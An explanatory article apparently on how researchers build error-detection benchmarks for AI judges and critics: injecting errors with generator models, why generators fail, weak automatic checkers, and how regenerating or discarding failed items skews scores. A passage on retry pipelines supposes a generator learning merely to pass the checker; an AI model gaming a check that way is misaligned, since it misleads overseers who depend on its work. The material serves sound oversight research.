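# Hand-editing model-generated benchmark data when the model does not follow instructions

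## Why benchmarks ask models to write wrong answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which researchers use to compare language models (programs that write text in reply to a prompt). In an error-detection benchmark, each item pairs a question with a worked answer, and the model or person taking the test, called the *detector*, must decide whether that answer contains a mistake. Some benchmarks also require the detector to find the step where the mistake occurs, identify its type, or explain it.

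Developers need such benchmarks because they use language models to grade the output of other language models. They call a model in this role a judge, or a critic if it writes comments on the mistakes it finds. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) introduced a benchmark for judges that covers factual accuracy, reasoning, instruction following and long-form writing. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic for program code and measured how often it found bugs that paid programmers had planted (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Models have tended to be weak at this work. Zou, Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to training that concentrates on correct answers, which exposes models to few mistakes (*Hide and Seek with LLMs*).

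The other main users of wrong answers study scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise models on work that people cannot easily check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) describes three families of methods. In critique, a model points out possible flaws to a human evaluator. In debate, two models argue before a less capable judge. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model must write solutions that a weaker one can check. Most experiments on these methods have recorded only whether the judge reached the right verdict, but a judge can reject a flawed answer for a reason unrelated to the flaw. To find out whether the judge identified the actual flaw, researchers need answers whose mistakes they already know.

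Researchers often get wrong answers for a benchmark by having a strong model write them. The *generator* is the language model they ask to write the benchmark's answers, and the *requested error* is the mistake, or type of mistake, they tell it to include. An *injected error* is any mistake that a model or a person puts into an answer on purpose.

### One item, and the same item gone wrong

An example problem asks how much it costs to cover a triangular flower bed with mulch, given a base of 8 metres, a height of 5 metres and a mulch price of $3 per square metre. The generator receives the problem, a correct solution and the instruction "use the wrong formula in step 2". The last two columns show two possible outputs.

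| | Correct solution | Flawed solution | Failed item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The bed is a triangle, base 8 m, height 5 m. | The bed is a triangle, base 8 m, height 5 m. | The bed is a triangle, base 8 m, height 5 m. |
| Step 2 | Area = ½ × 8 × 5 = 20 m² | Area = 8 × 5 = 40 m² | Area = (8 × 5) ÷ 2 = 20 m² |
| Step 3 | 20 × 3 = $60 | 40 × 3 = $120 | 20 × 3 = $60 |
| Label | Correct | Flawed: step 2, wrong formula | Flawed: step 2, wrong formula |

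In the flawed solution, the generator used the formula for a rectangle, as instructed. Step 3 multiplies correctly but uses the wrong area from an earlier step, so the benchmark's makers also need a rule for labeling the steps after a mistake. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics, counts every step that derives from an earlier mistake as incorrect. In other benchmarks, the task is only to find the first incorrect step.

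In the last column, the generator wrote the formula in a different form and solved the problem correctly. The label is still "flawed" because it came from the instruction and nobody checked it against the text. The benchmark therefore counts a detector as correct only if it wrongly calls the answer flawed.

A *failed item* is a generated answer that does not contain the requested error. For example, the generator might have found the area correctly and then written 20 × 3 = $50. The label "flawed" would still be true, but the location and type of error in the label would be false. A generator may also decline to write a wrong answer. Researchers who notice a failed item can ask for a new answer, throw the item out, correct its label, or rewrite step 2 themselves. Rewriting the step produces a *hand-edited item*, a generated answer whose content a person changed before it entered the benchmark.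 Its *provenance*, the record of who or what wrote each part, then includes both the generator and the person.

False labels of this kind have misled research. For *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had a model write correct and incorrect answers about Turkish texts, then asked three judges to pick the correct answer in each pair. One judge, GLM, chose correctly only 61% of the time on a set of 200 items. The deficit persisted as the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and Ballı had built a detailed explanation for it before reading the items. In 12.2% of them, the "incorrect" answer repeated the correct one word for word, so the judge had nothing to choose between, and most of the rest broke off after a few words of conversational filler. A length limit meant for the judges' one-letter replies had also been applied to the generator. After the limit was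 raised, GLM scored 100% on 80 items. The case shows that a larger sample does not protect against false labels, but the 12.2% does not indicate how often generators fail, because the cause was a programming error and not a model ignoring its instructions.

### Why researchers inject errors

A program could make the edits instead, for instance by changing the first number in each solution. Such edits are easy to check, since any edit that leaves the text unchanged has failed. In Ballı's test on 50 sentences, the program left 20 unchanged by design, and comparing the edited texts with the originals caught all 20. No check this simple exists for an answer that a model composed freely. But a program can make only the kinds of mistake that someone has written rules for, and the results can read unnaturally. An instruction such as "Use the wrong formula" requires picking a formula that a confused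 student might use. Researchers who want varied, plausible mistakes in many subjects therefore tend to use a model, even though its answers are harder to check.

The researcher knows where the mistake is, whoever makes the edit. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning to see which best helped 50 people check it. They judged natural mistakes too hard to control across six layouts, so they prepared 42 flawed solutions with exactly one error each and verified them by hand. They could then score whether participants picked the step with the error. Participants picked it 95.5% of the time with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 52.2% of the time when the model had filled in a reusable template.

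Known errors also make free-form criticism easier to grade. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate written critiques of code, but worried that the contractors could not verify obscure claims or notice what a critique had left out. Raters who had a description of a known bug agreed with one another more than raters who did not. Many unmodified answers also contain no serious problem, so a critic tested on them has little to find.

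Injection also lets researchers control the mix of answers. They can request equal numbers of calculation errors and false premises, or equal numbers of flawed and correct answers. With natural output, the proportions depend on what the models happen to produce. Only 4 of the 72 Claude Sonnet 4 solutions that Pandit and colleagues collected were correct throughout, which leaves few chances to test whether a detector wrongly rejects that model's correct solutions.

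The third advantage is that each flawed answer is paired with a correct one. An item in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* consists of an instruction, a correct answer and an altered version of that answer. If a judge accepts both versions, the difficulty of the question cannot explain why it treated them alike. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) extends this design to test whether three judges checked the reasoning in a solution or only the final answer. It used fixed rules to make four corrupted versions of each of 720 correct mathematical solutions, damaging the reasoning and the final answer separately. Each judge evaluated every version. McNemar's test, the statistical test for such pairs, uses only the solutions on which a judge's verdict changed between two versions, so differences in topic and difficulty between solutions do not affect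 the comparison.

The alternative is to collect *natural errors*, mistakes that a model or person made while trying to answer correctly, but somebody must then find them. Pandit and colleagues chose this route because injected errors may not resemble the ones models actually make. Their annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent over 500 hours on 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps, or more than two and a half hours per solution. For the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, two clinicians assessed a model's answer to each of 319 questions and reported a median of 29 minutes per question. Even so, the researchers had to mark 97 of the questions as unreliable because neither clinician arrived at the answer in the official key.

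*MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting faults in systems where several models work together, compares how much human time labelling takes. One hand-labelled collection took 84.3 person-hours for 184 records, about 27.5 minutes each, while a collection with faults injected by a program needed no human annotators. The difference is smaller when a model writes the errors, because careful researchers read the results. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* vetted every altered answer by hand. Still, confirming that step 2 contains the requested error usually takes less work than searching a whole proof for an error that may not be there.

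### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Suppose a detector reads 100 flawed answers and their 100 correct twins, with these results:

| | Detector says "flawed" | Detector says "correct" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The *detection rate* is the share of flawed answers that the detector calls flawed, here 80/100, or 80%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that it calls flawed, here 10/100, or 10%. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that calls every answer flawed has a detection rate of 100%. A detector can also recognise that an answer is flawed without finding the mistake, so finding the mistake needs a separate score.

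A detector's average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one kind of step. Pandit and colleagues report both the ordinary mean of a detector's accuracy on correct and incorrect steps and the harmonic mean, which falls sharply when either accuracy is low. GPT-4.1 scored 56.2% on the first measure and 24.7% on the second, which implies about 98% accuracy on one kind of step and 14% on the other. Since weaker models in that study marked nearly every step as correct, the 14% is almost certainly GPT-4.1's accuracy on incorrect steps. People can err in the opposite direction. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, the false alarm rate was 7.7% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 20.8% for a layout that split the problem into subproblems, even though participants most often named that layout as best for locating errors.

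Failed items distort these numbers in a predictable way. Let *D* be the detector's detection rate on answers that really are flawed, *F* its false alarm rate, and *p* the share of "flawed" answers that the generator in fact solved correctly. If the detector treats those like any other correct answers, then

measured detection rate = (1 − *p*) × *D* + *p* × *F*.

With *D* at 80%, *F* at 10% and *p* at 10%, the measured rate is 73%. A perfect detector would score 90%. The measured rate is lower than *D* by *p* × (*D* − *F*), so the difference is largest for the best detectors and zero for one that guesses at random. A benchmark with many such items makes good and bad detectors look more alike than they are.

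### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. An error-detection benchmark is meant to measure the ability to find mistakes. A failed item makes the score a less accurate measure of that ability because it gives a detector credit for reporting a mistake that does not exist.

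An *artifact* is a feature left by how the data were made that lets a detector identify the label without using the ability being tested. If every flawed answer were shorter than its correct version, a detector could score perfectly by counting words. McAleese and colleagues looked for artifacts by training models to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models struggled, which is reassuring. Larger models did steadily better, which is ambiguous because they may have picked up traces of the editing or simply recognised the bug.

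*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviewed how much attention benchmark makers generally pay to validity. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, three covered from 2018 to 2024 and the others from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 articles. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what its items were, how it scored them, and what its makers claimed based on the scores.

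Nearly every article had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% of the benchmarks took at least some of their items from language models. They also write that 47.5% generated synthetic examples to enlarge the benchmark, but they do not explain how the two figures relate. In their checklist, they advise benchmark makers to verify the quality and relevance of every item, especially in large or automatically generated sets. They do not estimate how many makers do this, and their questionnaire for reviewers covered where items came from but not how anyone had checked them.

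Some of these percentages are less reliable than they look. Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.561 on the source of a benchmark's items, which is the basis for the 31.2%. It was only 0.073, barely better than chance, on whether a paper defined its target ability, so the 78.2% deserves little weight.

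## How models fail to write the error they were asked for

The most obvious failure is when the model solves the problem correctly. In *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, Yang and Li (2026) give an example in which a model was asked to make a careless slip in this problem: fifteen more than a quarter of a number is 27, so what is the number? The model subtracted 15, multiplied 12 by 4 and got the correct answer, 48. A response that did follow the request multiplies by 3 instead of 4 in the last step and gets 36.

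A generator can also write a wrong answer with a different type of error from the one requested. If the benchmark scores the type of error, it marks down a detector that correctly describes the actual mistake.

A model may give no answer at all, either because it declines to write something false or because it imitates an ignorant student so thoroughly that it never commits to a claim. Yang and Li requested an error caused by missing knowledge on a problem asking whether a certain set of points is a subspace of the plane (it is not). The model wrote as a student who was not sure which properties to check, vaguely recalled something about being "closed under addition", and could not decide. The response sounds like a student with a gap in knowledge, but it contains no claim about the set that a detector could call wrong.

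Researchers often tell the generator to explain the error it has put in. In the last kind of failure, the explanation describes an error that isn't in the text. In the flower-bed problem, the note might read "I used the formula for a rectangle in step 2" while step 2 still reads (8 × 5) ÷ 2 = 20. This is easy to overlook because anyone who reads the note first expects to find the mistake.

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) reports several of these failures from the construction of its benchmark, FBI. The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo to add errors to answers. They wrote separate instructions for each category of error, read a quarter of the altered answers in each category, and revised the instructions until they were satisfied. The model still sometimes made a different change from the one they wanted, made the right change in the wrong style, or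 explained the error accurately without putting it in the answer.

Students who knew the literature on language models then compared every altered answer with its original and sorted it as valid, invalid or score-invariant, meaning that the text had changed but did not deserve a lower mark. The researchers kept the score-invariant answers as controls and added paraphrases from another model, which made 516 answers that a good judge should not penalise. The other 1,884 altered answers in the benchmark are flawed. In describing the sorting, the researchers do not say how many drafts fell into each group, so we know that these failures happen but not how often. The stated test for a valid item was whether it deserved a lower mark, so a draft with a different error from the one requested could pass.

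### Yang and Li's measurements

Yang and Li wanted wrong answers for tutoring systems and teacher training, where it matters why a student went wrong. They adapted a 2015 classification of programming students' errors, keeping five classes and dropping two that describe correct but poor work. The examples below come from their prompts.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mental typo | A slip in otherwise sound working | 4 × 3 = 11 |
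| Knowledge gap | A missing definition, term or formula | Misstating what a p-value is |
| Misconception | A faulty mental model | Taking the square root of the standard deviation to get the variance, instead of squaring it |
| Wrong choice | The wrong procedure for the problem | Using 4!/52! for the chance of drawing an ace |
| Structural blindness | Failure to see how the parts of a problem interact | 30 students like maths, 20 like science and 10 like both, so 50 − 10 = 40 like only one (the answer is 30) |

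The class of an error depends on the reasoning, and the final answer often does not reveal it. Yang and Li show one successful response in each class to the same university-level integral problem, whose correct answer is −π/3. The responses with the knowledge gap, the misconception and the wrong choice all reach 0. A program that compares final answers could confirm that all three are wrong but could not identify which one contains the requested error.

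For the main experiment they took the first 20 questions from their copy of TheoremQA, a set of problems in mathematics, physics, computing and finance. Pairing each question with each class gives 100 combinations, which they call cells. They ran the 100 cells through nine pipelines and three model configurations, for 2,700 cells in all. In one configuration o3 wrote the answers and GPT-4o checked them. In the other two, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini did both jobs. A cell counts as a success only if it meets three conditions at once:

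success = *W* × *T* × *N*

Here *W* is 1 if the final answer is wrong, *T* is 1 if the error belongs to the requested class, and *N* is 1 if the response is not a refusal. Each is 0 otherwise. The success rate is the average over all cells.

Every pipeline gave the generator the definitions of all five classes and some worked examples. Yang and Li had first tried a separate generator for each class, but these generators often produced errors that belonged to a neighbouring class, especially between misconception and wrong choice. The pipelines differed in what else the generator received and in whether a checker could reject a draft. After a rejection, the generator tried again until the checker accepted a draft, with no limit on the number of attempts.

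| What the generator receives | Checker | o3 + GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 examples (the baseline) | None | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 8 examples, correct answer | None | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 8 examples, correct answer | Language model | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 8 examples, correct answer, last rejected draft with reasons | Language model | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 8 examples, correct answer, last rejected draft with reasons | Language model with a summary of the subject | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
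| 25 examples, correct answer, last rejected draft with reasons | Language model | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 25 examples, correct answer, last rejected draft with reasons, subject summary | Language model with a summary of the subject | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| A mixture that depends on the class | Language model, with a mixture that depends on the class | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 8 examples, correct answer | Small trained classifier | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

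The baseline succeeded in 55%, 63% and 58% of cells in the three configurations, and no pipeline did better than 71%. Supplying the correct answer changed these rates by +7, −1 and +5 percentage points. Adding a checker and feeding its objections back to the generator raised them by a further 9, 7 and 3 points. Tripling the number of examples lowered the success rate in all three configurations.

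These differences are mostly too small to trust. Yang and Li recalculated every rate for all the ways of redrawing the 20 questions with replacement. GPT-5's best rate, 0.70, then ranged from 0.62 to 0.78, which is wider than the range across all nine GPT-5 pipelines (0.61 to 0.70). In 16 of 18 comparisons between pipelines, the direction of the difference was uncertain. The two clear effects were both in the o3 with GPT-4o configuration, where feedback raised the rate by 21 points and the longer set of examples lowered it. The experiment therefore supports the overall failure rate, roughly a third of requests, better than it supports a choice of pipeline.

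The table shows 1,733 successes in 2,700 cells (64%). Another 424 cells (16%) are refusals by Yang and Li's definition. The remaining 543 (20%) are either correct answers or errors of the wrong class, but the number of each is unknown because the labeller recorded only whether a response was both wrong and on target. The split matters to a benchmark maker because the label "flawed" is false only for the correct answers.

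### How much depends on the definition of a refusal

All 424 refusals came from requests for a knowledge gap. A program flagged any response containing phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "I vaguely recall", even if it then gave a definite wrong answer. An author had already judged 376 of the 424 to be wrong and on target.

Dropping this rule raises the average success rate from 0.64 to 0.71 for o3 with GPT-4o, from 0.65 to 0.83 for GPT-5, and from 0.65 to 0.79 for GPT-5-mini. These averages cover the seven pipelines that supply the correct answer and do not use the trained classifier. On these pipelines, GPT-5 fails about 35% of the time with the rule and 17% without it.

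Neither definition quite fits an error-detection benchmark. A response that never commits to an answer contains no error to detect, so it makes sense to exclude it. But a response that says "I vaguely recall" and then states a false theorem does contain an injected error. The phrase would still be a serious artifact if the benchmark's correct answers never hedged this way, because a detector could learn to treat hedging as a sign of error. The program puts both kinds of response in the same category, and Yang and Li have not measured how accurately it sorts them.

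The program is also a poor measure of refusals in the everyday sense. The phrases it searches for mostly express uncertainty, so it would probably miss a flat statement that the model will not write false mathematics and leave it among the 543 unexplained failures. The "refusals" it did catch look more like models following the instruction too literally, by portraying a student who admits to lacking knowledge when they were asked for one who simply lacks it.

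Structural blindness was the other difficult class, with success rates between 0.30 and 0.75, and none of its failures involved a flagged phrase. The remaining three classes averaged between 0.77 and 0.92 in every configuration. In a pilot, an author read 100 GPT-5 drafts and found that 18 missed the requested class. These included 10 of the 20 drafts for structural blindness and 8 of the other 80.

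The pilot's 18% failure rate is much lower than the 38% in the main experiment for GPT-5 with the correct answer and no checker. The refusal rule probably explains the difference. In the main experiment, all 20 knowledge-gap cells failed, as did 18 of the other 80, and 10 of those 18 were requests for structural blindness. If the pilot did not count hedging as a failure, the two results agree.

A single overall failure rate is therefore a poor guide for planning a benchmark. A researcher can expect most drafts to be usable when asking for arithmetic slips, but only about half when asking for errors about how the parts of a problem fit together, at least with these models.

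### Why automatic checks miss failures

In the pilot, Yang and Li had GPT-5 judge its own drafts to see whether a model could screen out the bad ones. It found a mismatch in 8% of the drafts, while the author found one in 18%. Even if all 8 of its objections were correct, it missed at least 10 of the author's 18. For structural blindness, GPT-5 reported 20% and the author 50%.

Yang and Li later tested the checkers more carefully by replaying stored drafts. Each checker gave one judgement on each of the 100 drafts that its own configuration had produced with the correct answer and no checker. They regenerated no drafts, so the test measures the checker's judgement without the effect of retrying. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

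| Checker | Drafts kept | Valid drafts among those kept | Invalid drafts rejected | Valid drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38 | 25 (66%) | 25 of 38 | 37 of 62 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 60 (65%) | 6 of 38 | 2 of 62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92 | 56 (61%) | 1 of 37 | 7 of 63 |

GPT-5 accepted almost every draft, and the share of valid drafts rose only from 62% before the check to 65% after it. GPT-4o was much stricter but rejected good drafts nearly as readily as bad ones, which left a smaller collection of about the same quality. GPT-5-mini made its collection slightly worse.

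The comparison is a little unfair to the checkers because their instructions did not mention refusals, and GPT-5's 38 invalid drafts include all 20 of the knowledge-gap ones. But even if all 6 of GPT-5's correct rejections were among the other 18 invalid drafts, it still missed 12 of those.

Yang and Li gave the checker both the draft and the requested class and asked whether they matched. This leading question may be part of the problem. A checker that had to name the class without a hint might do better, but they did not test that.

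Asking the same model to check drafts again catches few of the invalid ones. A fresh copy of GPT-5 re-examined 100 drafts that GPT-5 had already accepted, 31 of which the author considered invalid. It rejected two of the invalid drafts and two valid ones.

The small trained classifier had a different defect. Yang and Li fine-tuned it on 1,600 drafts they had judged themselves, and later discovered that the training text for each draft included their verdict, which the classifier was supposed to predict. It could therefore learn to read the verdict, which new drafts don't contain. In the replay, it accepted 92% to 98% of drafts and rejected only 3%, 13% and 19% of the invalid ones in the three configurations.

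Retrying after a rejection cannot repair a weak check. Let *v* be the share of drafts that are valid, *a* the chance that the checker accepts a valid draft, and *b* the chance that it accepts an invalid one. The chance that it accepts any given draft is

*A* = *v* × *a* + (1 − *v*) × *b*,

and the share of valid drafts among those it accepts is *v* × *a* / *A*. The number of attempts does not appear in the second expression. With GPT-5's figures from the replay (*v* = 0.62, *a* = 0.97, *b* = 0.84), the checker accepts 92% of first drafts, and by the second attempt it has accepted something for over 99% of requests. About 65% of what it accepts is valid in either case. This assumes that each new draft is as likely to be valid as the one before. Feedback could improve the odds, as it seems to have done for o3, and a question that the generator finds especially hard could worsen them.

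Yang and Li ran three of the GPT-5 pipelines on 180 more questions, with at most five attempts per cell. The table shows the share of cells in which the checker had accepted a draft by each attempt.

| Pipeline | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as checker, no feedback | 54.7% | 68.4% | 74.1% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| Language model as checker, with feedback | 55.2% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 86.8% | 88.9% |
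| Trained classifier as checker | 94.2% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

Nobody labelled these drafts, so the figures measure only how often the checker accepted them, and 88.9% should not be read as a success rate. The classifier trained on leaked verdicts accepted drafts most often, but that doesn't show that it makes the best pipeline. Feedback led to faster acceptance, but a generator that sees the checker's objections might be learning either to write a better error or merely to pass the check.

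The first column is also hard to interpret. On the original 20 questions, the GPT-5 pipeline without feedback needed 1.28 attempts on average, so the checker must have accepted at least 72% of first drafts. On the new questions it accepted 54.7%. Either GPT-5 wrote worse drafts for the new questions or the checker was stricter, and only human labels could show which.

The existing human labels also have weaknesses. One author assigned all 2,700 in a single pass, knowing which class and pipeline each response came from. No second person labelled any of them, so there is no measure of agreement, and Yang and Li call the results provisional. Someone who expects a response to show structural blindness may well see it even when it is absent, which would make the true failure rate higher than reported. The 20 questions were also simply the first in the file, and each cell comes from a single run.

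### Errors that passed every check

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used a stricter series of checks and then audited the errors that passed. They were testing software that reads a research paper and lists its faults, so they injected errors into 74 papers from eight fields. A program found passages that could hold an error. Gemini-3 Flash Preview, the generator, chose from these passages, wrote a replacement for each one it chose and explained why the replacement was wrong.

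The generator produced 3,670 edits. A program removed those that matched the original text, overlapped another edit or broke the formatting, and 3,577 remained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered four questions about each edit:

- Is the new passage well formed?
- Does the paper contain evidence to judge it against?
- Does the edit contradict that evidence?
- Is the change merely cosmetic, or does it look like a typo?

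After this step and the removal of duplicates, 3,365 edits were left. The automatic checks had discarded about 8%.

One author then examined 40 of the surviving edits, 10 from each of four types, and judged that 33 were valid errors, 2 were not errors, and 5 were ambiguous.

| Type of error | Valid, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Surface (signs, indices, numbers, computations) | 8 |
| False claims | 7 |
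| Faulty logic | 9 |
| Experimental design and interpretation | 9 |

The overall rate of 82.5% is imprecise. For a simple random sample of this size, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 91%. The sample also weighted each error type equally, but the benchmark has far more surface errors and false claims than errors of logic. Weighting the four rates by the benchmark's proportions gives about 80%.

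The faulty edits got through despite a checklist designed to stop them. In one, the program had marked only the multiplication sign in "5 × 10⁻⁶" as the passage to replace. The edit produced the garbled "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶", even though the first question on the checklist is whether the passage is well formed. Other doubtful edits changed an empirical claim to one that no identifiable passage in the paper contradicted. The new claim was therefore unsupported but not demonstrably false, which the checklist also covers.

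The audit shares a weakness with Yang and Li's labels. The auditor saw the generator's explanation and the checker's evidence next to each edit, which makes a borderline case look more convincing. The two success rates are not comparable. Nguyen and colleagues let the generator choose which passages to alter and which of the suitable errors to use, and it had to change only a short passage. The auditor then decided whether the result was a genuine error. Yang and Li assigned both the question and the error class, and the generator had to write a whole solution around the error.

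### What might cause the failures

Two studies of simulated students are relevant to why a capable model has trouble being wrong on request. *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) used multiple-choice mathematics questions for schoolchildren. Teachers had written the wrong options and labelled many of them with the misconception that leads to them. A model was given a question and a description of a misconception, and had to choose the answer a student with that misconception would give. The researchers also measured how often the model could solve the questions normally.

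| Model | Solves the question | Gives the misconception's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |

All four models were much better at solving problems than at simulating a particular error. The wrong answer they were asked for was one of four options, so a model guessing at random would have picked it a quarter of the time. Writing a flawed solution without options to choose from is presumably harder. The two most capable models did better at both tasks, but GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 7 points in solving and only 2 in simulating. The scores do not separate misses where the model chose the correct answer from those where it chose a different wrong one.

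In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested whether a model can keep making an error. Seven models played a student who had already given a wrong answer, such as 63 for 82 − 25, which comes from subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The student then received one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different one from the same area of mathematics, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. A convincing student would change to the right answer mainly after targeted feedback.

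The models changed to the right answer almost regardless of the feedback they received. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B did so 96% of the time after targeted feedback, 94% after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback. Llama-3.1-8B was somewhat more selective, at 73%, 68% and 59%. The researchers score selectivity as the rate after targeted feedback minus the average of the other two rates, so a perfectly selective student would score 1. No model scored above 0.14 with prompting alone, and the models that most often corrected themselves without guidance scored lowest.

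In another test, the models first wrote out the reasoning behind the wrong answer. Several of the stronger models produced coherent reasoning that matched the misconception, then abandoned it as soon as they received feedback. Do and colleagues conclude that the models solve the problem again from their own knowledge whenever something signals a mistake.

This evidence is about keeping an error, whereas a generator has to create one. The researchers supplied the wrong answer without naming the misconception behind it, then told the model that the answer was wrong. A generator is told no such thing while it writes its first draft. The study still makes it plausible that a model will correct itself halfway through a flawed solution, particularly if the solution is long and the model rereads its own steps, but nobody in these studies observed that directly.

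A popular explanation is that developers train models to give correct answers, so the models tend to return to them. Zou and colleagues give a similar reason for models' weakness at detecting errors. The explanation fits the results, but neither study of simulated students tested it, because neither compared models that differed only in how much their training had rewarded correctness. The closest comparison is between two 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The version that reasons at length before it answers corrected itself more often than the ordinary version, but the difference was at most 2 percentage points under each kind of feedback, which is too small to draw a conclusion from.

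Further training can reduce the problem, though this does not prove that ordinary training caused it. Do and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on examples of students who changed their minds only for a good reason. The selectivity score of Qwen3-4B rose by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.250 on the multiple-choice questions. The score of Llama-3.1-8B rose by 0.447 and 0.090. Ross and Andreas trained Llama-3.1-8B on mistakes it had generated itself. They gave extra weight to examples where an inferred misconception led back to the same wrong answer, and discarded those where the simulated student got the answer right. Accuracy rose from 40.8% to 44.4%.

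Some failures come more from the request than from the model. Ross and Andreas mention a misconception described as not finding "the largest number minus the smallest number" when calculating a range. That description fits many wrong answers, and nothing in it identifies the one the researcher had in mind. The class definitions in Yang and Li's experiment are similarly open to dispute, which may be one reason structural blindness did so badly. Three of their 20 questions had true-or-false answers, so only one wrong answer was possible and only the reasoning could show the class. Faulty software can also cause failures, as with the half-marked number in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark and the length limit that cut off Ballı's answers.

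A vague request has to be rewritten and a program error has to be fixed, because a stronger generator will not solve either problem. If the model is solving the problem despite a clear instruction, a stronger model might follow the instruction more faithfully, or it might correct itself even more quickly. Yang and Li found almost the same average success rate for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which does not favour either prediction. To test whether training is the cause, researchers could send identical requests to one model before and after the training stage that rewards correct answers, then count correct solutions separately from errors of the wrong type.

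## Regenerate, discard, relabel or edit

When a generator fails to write the requested error, the researcher's choice of what to do with the failed item affects which errors the benchmark contains. Suppose a researcher wants 100 flawed answers, 50 with arithmetic slips and 50 with structural errors (mistakes in how the parts of a problem fit together). The generator succeeds on 90% of the requests for slips and 50% of the requests for structural errors, close to the pattern Yang and Li found. A detector catches 90% of slips and 50% of structural errors. If every request had succeeded, its detection rate would be (45 + 25) / 100 = 70%. Instead, the researcher has 30 failed items, 5 meant to contain slips and 25 meant to contain structural errors.

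### Regenerating

The cheapest way to fill the gaps is to regenerate each failed item until a draft passes. This takes an average of 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1 drafts for a slip and 2 for a structural error, so the full set needs about 156 drafts instead of 100. Generating drafts costs little, but each one also needs checking, and a weak checker lets failed items through no matter how many drafts are generated.

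Retrying restores the even split between the two types, but it can still change the mix within a type. Suppose the generator attempts a blatant error in half of the structural drafts and a subtle error in the other half. It succeeds at 80% of the blatant errors and 20% of the subtle ones, and the detector catches 70% of the blatant errors and 30% of the subtle ones. The average success rate and the average detection rate are both still 50%. But when a subtle attempt fails, the next draft may be a blatant one, so blatant errors end up as 80% of the accepted structural items. The detector then catches 62% of the structural errors instead of 50%, and the overall detection rate rises from 70% to 76%. The researcher would not notice this from the item counts, which would still be 50 of each type.

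A more specific request, such as one that names the step and the wrong formula, prevents the generator from substituting an easier error, but hard requests stay unfilled for longer. If the generator has a 10% chance of fulfilling a request on each attempt, the request will still be unfilled after five attempts 59% of the time.

### Discarding

Throwing out the failed items leaves 45 slips and 25 structural errors. On average the detector catches 40.5 of the slips and 12.5 of the structural errors, which is 53 out of 70, or 75.7%. The detector is no better than before, but its score rose by almost 6 points because the benchmark lost half of its harder items.

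The same calculation works for any number of error types. Let *w* be the intended share of a type, *s* the generator's success rate on it and *d* the detector's detection rate. After discarding,

detection rate = Σ *w s d* / Σ *w s*,

and the difference from the intended rate is Cov(*s*, *d*) / *s̄*. The numerator is the covariance of *s* and *d* across types, weighted by *w*, and *s̄* is the average success rate. In the example this is 0.04 / 0.7 = 0.057. Discarding therefore does no harm on average if the types that are hard to write are no harder or easier to detect than the rest. It inflates the score if they are harder to detect, as in the example, and lowers it if they are easier. Either could happen. A wrong digit deep in a long calculation is easy to write and easy to miss.

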